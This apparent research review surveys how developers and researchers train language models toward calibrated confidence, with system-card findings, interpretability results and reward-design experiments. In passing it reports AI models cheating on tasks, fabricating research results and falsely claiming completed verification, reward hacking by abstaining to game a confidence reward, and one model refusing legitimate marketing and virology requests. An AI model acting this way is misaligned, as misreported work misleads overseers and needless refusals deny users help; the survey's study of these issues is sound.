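The GPT-5 card of August 2025 is more specific about honesty than about facts. OpenAI writes that one focus of training was reducing factual errors, and that it trained the models to browse effectively for current information and to make fewer errors when relying on their own knowledge. The card doesn't describe the rewards or the data.

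To train honesty, OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning version tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. As with Schulman's incentive, an admission scored higher than a false claim of success. In traffic like ChatGPT's, OpenAI found deceptive behavior in 2.1% of the model's responses, compared with 4.8% for o3. It is unclear whether this training carries over to factual questions. An impossible task usually gives some sign that it is impossible, such as an error message from a broken tool, but a model that misremembers a birthday gets no such sign.

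By the time of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI's account of training had shrunk to a few general sentences. The card describes the data in broad categories and explains that reinforcement learning teaches the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Its section on hallucinations gives results but no training method. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the specific flagged error significantly less often. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones, which suggests that the differences come partly from knowledge and not just caution.

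One measure in the card bears more directly on confidence. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and used another model to label the replies. OpenAI predicted that cases of "concealed uncertainty" would fall by 10% relative to GPT-5.5 and cases of misrepresenting whether work was complete by about 30%. Replies with fabricated facts became more common, though OpenAI says they remain very rare and that its judge for this category is imprecise. OpenAI tested many categories with a lenient significance threshold and no correction for the number of tests, so a 10% change in one of them is weak evidence.

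A model conceals uncertainty when it is uncertain but its reply doesn't show it. A confidently wrong model has no uncertainty to conceal, so it could score perfectly on this measure and still be badly calibrated.

Other training goals can work against calibration. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol took severely misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, the model edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence is partly responsible. A model trained to keep going until a task is finished may be more likely to report that it has finished when it has not.

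### What Anthropic's constitution asks for

Anthropic describes the calibration it wants from Claude in much more detail than the training meant to produce it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration as a component of honesty. It states that Claude's uncertainty should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. It also states that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and avoid expressing a belief with more or less confidence than it has.

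The first demand is close to calibration as researchers measure it, since confidence that follows good evidence should roughly match accuracy. The second is that a model's words match its confidence. A model that is 95% sure of its answers, says so every time and is right 60% of the time meets the second demand but fails the first. Training could improve either one without the other. In Kumaran's results, stated confidence predicted a model's later choices much better than it predicted correctness, which suggests that the two do differ in practice.

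Askell and colleagues write that the constitution plays a crucial role in training and that its content directly shapes Claude's behavior. When Anthropic announced the constitution, it added that Claude also uses the document to produce training data, including conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's description doesn't specify how these rankings compare a hedged correct answer with a firm one.

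The Mythos Preview card gives no more detail. In the section that reports the net scores, Anthropic calls reducing hallucinations and improving honesty "a core training objective" for Claude, but it doesn't specify the rewards, the example answers or the confidence at which the model should abstain. Elsewhere, it writes that the model went through substantial post-training to align its behavior with the constitution, and that it hires crowdworkers for preference selection, among other tasks. Human preferences therefore still play some part in training, including any tendency the raters have to favor fluent answers.

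The closest thing to a method is Anthropic's test of how well the model follows the constitution. Each grader scores one part of the document, and Anthropic describes these parts as "concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal". It doesn't say whether it used them for training. If it did, the reward for honesty would come from another model's score of whether the tone of a conversation fits the facts. The grader would catch a firm answer to a question it identifies as disputed, but if both models made the same factual error, it would reward the model for stating that error firmly.

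Anthropic compares Mythos Preview's honesty results with those of earlier Claude models, not with those of the same model before post-training. It could make the second comparison because it saves snapshots of its models during training. The Mythos Preview system card includes an analysis of how post-training affected the model's tendency to take transgressive actions, but Anthropic has published no similar analysis of calibration since its 2022 experiment with RLHF models.

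### A default of not answering

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides some evidence about what Anthropic's training produced by tracing the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognizable idea, and tracked which features strengthened or weakened others.

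When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question is about someone familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model responds. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model declined.

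They then artificially activated the "known answer" features or suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model fairly consistently claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess. This shows that the features help cause the refusal.

The same mechanism can explain some ordinary errors. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model didn't know the answer. When they asked about a less famous researcher, the model declined to answer.

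Deciding whether to answer by whether a name is familiar is a crude substitute for calibration. It works when the model has the relevant facts about the people whose names it recognizes, and it fails on obscure questions about famous people. If the model usually decides this way, its errors should be concentrated in those questions. A test about obscure people would then make the model look better than it is, and a test about public figures, such as PersonQA, could make it look worse than it is.

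The researchers studied a finished model from 2024, so their results don't show which training step built the mechanism or whether newer Claude models have it. A default of declining is unlikely to come from pretraining, because the text a base model imitates seldom includes "I can't answer that" as a reply to a question, so post-training is the more plausible source. The researchers also examined a small number of prompts and didn't measure confidence or accuracy across many answers, so the result doesn't show how much the model's ECE changed.

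### Whether abstaining makes a model needlessly unhelpful

Rewarding abstention can teach a model to decline questions it could have answered. Schulman's warning about examples that teach a model to withhold information reflects a similar worry. *KARL* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can make the problem more extreme on short factual questions. When the researchers used a fixed reward for each of the three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained), models quickly abstained more at the expense of accuracy, often until they abstained on every question.

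A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 30% of questions and a 10% chance on the rest. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns 0. The best policy is to answer only the first group, which earns an average of 0.27 per question. But early in training, the model may not yet have learned to abstain mainly on the questions it is likely to get wrong. If it answers everything, it gets 35.5% right and averages −0.29 per question, so abstaining more often on all questions raises its reward.

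GRPO then can't undo the result, because it trains only on differences in score within a group of responses. If all of them abstain, they all score the same and the model has nothing more to learn from. *KARL* calls this an "abstention trap". In the example, a penalty of 0.25 instead of 1 would avoid the trap, since answering everything would then earn 0.19. But the model would also learn to guess whenever its chance of being right was above 20%.

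The trap is a training failure that a developer would notice at once. The objection is harder to answer for models that abstain sensibly but often, as GPT-5-thinking-mini did on about half of SimpleQA's questions. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini suggests that GPT-5-thinking-mini lost very few right answers by abstaining. SimpleQA is also deliberately hard, so people with ordinary questions would see far fewer abstentions. Still, someone who can easily check an answer may prefer a guess that is right one time in four to no answer.

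One reply is that the model should adjust to the user. Kalai and colleagues would do this by stating the penalty in the question, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that this kind of training largely preserved a model's general capabilities. But users rarely state a penalty, so developers still have to choose a default. The accounts above imply defaults ranging from close to zero in Meta's procedure to 80% in Schulman's example, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the one it uses.

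A model can also hedge instead of answering outright or abstaining. An answer like "probably 1852, but I'm not certain" gives the user both a guess and a warning. As the earlier calculation showed, training will produce such answers only if the penalty for a hedged mistake is small enough. The hedge is useful only if the model uses it more often when it is likely to be wrong, so adding "I'm not certain" to every answer is uninformative.

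Developers can also reduce the drawback of abstaining by letting a model search the web when it lacks the knowledge to answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to browse as well as to make fewer errors from memory. Good calibration matters more when a model can search, because its confidence has to guide when it does so. Searching doesn't help when the answer isn't online or the model has no search tool.

Anthropic treats excessive caution as a fault. One dimension of its constitution test measures whether the model recognizes that caution has downsides or treats it as automatically correct. In the lowest-scoring conversations with Mythos Preview, the more common failure was too much caution. For example, the model refused to write marketing copy for a legitimate financial product and declined to discuss published virology research. It refused because of possible harm, and presumably knew enough to help.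 A single refusal rate would combine such refusals with admissions of ignorance, so a developer would have to count the two separately to show that its factuality training had not made the model less helpful.

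## Experiments that try to restore calibration through training

Developers rarely publish how their own training affects calibration, but outside researchers have tried several remedies on open-weight models and measured calibration error before and after. Some remedies change the reward model, some recalibrate the model after preference training, and others reward the model during reinforcement learning for stating its confidence accurately.

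### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues found that reward models prefer high confidence scores even on bad answers, then tested two corrections that don't require checking whether an answer is true.

PPO-M changes the comparisons that train the reward model. The researchers took pairs of preferred and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low one. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model to favor the confident copy of the preferred answer and the unconfident copy of the rejected one.

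PPO-C leaves the reward model as it is. The training program removes the confidence score from the answer, gets a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer with a reward of 3 earns 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 10%. An answer with a reward of 1 earns 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.8 at 10%.

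The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on four multiple-choice tests, with direct answers.

| Test | ECE, ordinary PPO | ECE, PPO-M | ECE, PPO-C | Accuracy, ordinary PPO | Accuracy, PPO-M | Accuracy, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 91.1% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 46.5% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
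| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 48.0% |

Both methods reduced ECE on every test with little loss of accuracy, and scores on two tests of conversational ability barely changed. The gains were smallest on the two hardest tests, where the models remained very overconfident. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.61 with the two methods, no better than with ordinary PPO (0.49 to 0.65). The models had learned to state lower confidence, but not to lower it specifically on wrong answers.

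The PPO-C formula helps explain this. The adjusted reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model maximizes it by stating 100% when its expected reward is above average and 0% otherwise. The formula gives no incentive to state 60% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. An above-average reward also doesn't mean that an answer is correct, particularly if the reward model scores fluent mistakes highly.

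### Repairing a model after preference training

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, since outsiders often have no access to earlier versions. In calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), they trained each of their four overconfident models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other tests, using log loss on the correct letter. A model that puts 99% on a wrong letter has a loss of at least 4.6 on that question, so the training strongly discourages confident mistakes.

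| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 63.3% | 65.1% |

These figures come from new questions in the same three tests. On a fourth test, ARC-Challenge, CFT reduced ECE to between 2.3% and 6.9%, but temperature scaling did as well or better for two of the four models and takes much less compute.

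He et al. found that supervised training on a toy task made a model overconfident on MMLU, but here supervised training had the opposite effect, probably because the questions were harder. A model can learn to be nearly certain on an easy task, but training on exam questions that it often gets wrong keeps penalizing it for certainty.

A second version, regularized CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. It sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each bin, and penalizes the model when its confidence differs from that accuracy. Accuracy on the three tests rose to between 60% and 85%, but ECE was 4.7% to 9.9%, higher than with plain CFT.

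Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with two regimes, separated by a target accuracy, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below the target, in the "calibratable" regime, training can remove the calibration error without losing accuracy. Above it, some error is unavoidable. In their theory, the ECE of a well-trained model in either regime is at most twice the distance between its accuracy and the target. If the target were 60%, a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE anywhere from zero to 20%, while a model with 70% accuracy would have an ECE above zero and no higher than 20%.

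A model in the upper regime could still reach a top-choice ECE of zero without changing any of its answers. If it is right 83% of the time, for example, it could put exactly 83% on its chosen letter every time. Its confidence would then be uninformative, but the regimes are defined without regard to that. The regime therefore limits calibration only if training can't produce this adjustment. The researchers say that finding the threshold for a given kind of model is an open problem.

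The accuracy gain was also mostly limited to the tests used for training, where regularized CFT beat plain CFT by 15 to 19 points. On ARC-Challenge, the two were within 1.4 points of each other. The experiments show a trade-off in only one training recipe and only for multiple-choice questions.

### Why a Brier reward favors honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state a confidence with each answer and use a proper scoring rule as part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the usual reward for being right:

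reward = c − (q − c)²

c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

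The score is highest for the honest figure, 60%, and any other figure lowers it by the square of its distance from 60%. With ordinary right-or-wrong grading, all five rows would score 0.60.

The first term of the reward keeps the model trying to answer correctly. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more. Without that term, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and an honest confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero, the highest reward possible. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favors both the best available answer and an honest confidence. The same is true of other proper scoring rules if their penalties have an upper limit and the reward for being right is large enough.

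### What the Brier reward achieved

Damani and colleagues at MIT trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO, but left out the division by the standard deviation that Bereket and Leskovec blame for overconfidence. The model reasoned, gave an answer, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then stated its confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers deleted one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed.

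| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier reward lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, this method also improved discrimination. A model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems showed the same pattern. Its ECE on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 when the reward was for correctness alone, and accuracy was almost equal. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

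Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Responses with the full analysis averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the correctness-only model.

The researchers also tried a reward for abstaining, with one point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. When they then asked the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. They attribute this to the reward, which can only teach the model whether its confidence is above or below 50%. Developers who train models to abstain may therefore see little improvement in the calibration of stated confidence.

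### Rewards that teach a model to give up

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed.

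| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier score counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. It would then earn more by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the log score, this is true whenever p is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues call this behavior confidence reward hacking. It doesn't always happen. Doubling the weight of the Brier score barely reduced Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, and Damani and colleagues did not see the behavior when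 they used a log score on HotpotQA.

A net score rewards a model for declining to answer when it is less than 50% sure. Declining is a problem when the developer wants a best guess with an honest statement of confidence.

Even with the standard Brier reward, Qwen 3 4B abstained on 25% of hard questions, up from 6% when it was rewarded for correctness alone, and its accuracy on them fell from 21.3% to 18.9%. In theory, the Brier reward doesn't favor abstaining, but it gives the model little incentive to try hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average.

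Tan and colleagues also ranked eight rewards by how heavily each penalizes overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Training for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, and rewards that penalized overconfidence more generally produced less of it. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on difficult mathematics, where many responses had the wrong format. Harsher rewards could also reduce accuracy. The harshest lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on the easiest of those mathematics problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

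Their theory connects the Brier reward to the explicit confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose, where a target of t sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). A stated confidence q can be treated as a decision to answer at every target below q and abstain at every target above it. If the grader adds up the results over all targets, weighting each by 2(1 − t), the total is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Stating a confidence under a Brier reward is therefore equivalent to being graded at every target at once, with more weight on the low ones.

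In some training runs, the model's average confidence got stuck near 10%, probably because it treated the 0-to-100 scale as 0 to 10. The researchers repeated those runs and left the failed ones out of the main results. On two Llama models, training collapsed under every reward they tried.

### Models that start out stuck on a few values

Even a good reward can only reinforce confidences that a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each of a set of mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before any further training. All three models almost always stated one of a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%.

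Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting a model that starts out stating only a few confidence values. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 40% confidence in one response out of 1,000, and training samples eight responses per question, that value comes up for fewer than one question in a hundred. After they trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, it still stated only a few values. It was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

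The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target equals the success rate of 40%. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the training data covers the whole range of confidence levels evenly. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

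The targets are right on average, but a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones will learn to output 70% sometimes and 20% other times, instead of 40%. Later reinforcement learning can correct this because the model's outputs now include a range of values to select from.

The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge. All the training used mathematics.

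| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, general | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then correctness and Brier score | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

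Running CalibSFT before each of four other reinforcement learning methods also lowered ECE. Averaged over all five methods, ECE on the general tests fell from 0.32 to 0.18, and accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT requires extra computing to generate 50 responses per question and train on them.

The starting point makes reinforcement learning less effective but does not prevent it from working. Even without CalibSFT, the Brier reward raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on the mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82. Results from Damani and colleagues also fit the diagnosis only partly. Their method reduced ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, but to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which had also been through post-training.

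### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

The largest models in these experiments have about 8 billion parameters. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, larger open-weight models lost less calibration in post-training, so frontier models may have less to repair. However, Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more likely to exploit a badly balanced reward by giving wrong answers on purpose. The math that makes honesty the highest-reward policy is the same at any size, but size could greatly affect how quickly a model learns that policy or finds a loophole.

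A harder obstacle is that the Brier reward requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. That is easy for a mathematics problem with a numerical answer but, as Schulman noted, a long answer is rarely entirely wrong. PPO-M and PPO-C use a reward model's judgment instead, but they produced smaller gains on hard questions and no better discrimination. A developer could have another model check each claim, as OpenAI did when it measured errors in GPT-5's long answers, but the checker's errors would then affect the confidence that the model learns to state.

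Calibration also weakens on unfamiliar subjects. The Brier-trained Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it trained on and 0.21 on other kinds. Averages can also hide variation. On CommonsenseQA, even the model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated, because it claimed 85% to 100% confidence on everything and every method got roughly 90% right. Developers train on far more varied material than these researchers did, which should help, but users will always ask some questions unlike those in training. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated its success on open conjectures by 51 points, which shows how large the error can be when a frontier model attempts an unusual task.

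Most of these methods train the confidence a model states, whereas the calibration loss OpenAI plotted for GPT-4 was in the probabilities of answer letters. Only the fine-tuning by Xiao and colleagues directly targeted those probabilities. The experiments stop after the calibration step, so they don't show whether its benefits would last through another round of preference training.

In their training accounts, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe ways to reduce false statements, but none describes rewarding stated confidence with a proper scoring rule. DeepSeek's reward for accurate self-assessment in mathematics comes closest. Developers may use such methods without publishing them. Research on the Brier reward continues outside the large companies. For example, *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

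According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a smaller company called TypeSafe says it trains its model Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but hasn't published the details. In an open reimplementation, the model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities and earns 1 minus the option's probability if it is right, or minus that probability if it is wrong. An option with a 70% chance of being right therefore earns −0.2 on average if the model gives it 90%, and zero if the model gives it 70%. This reward trains the option probabilities directly. When the right answer is already known, as on an exam, *Narrow Decision Models* recommends skipping reinforcement learning and training on the scoring rule directly, which reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling.
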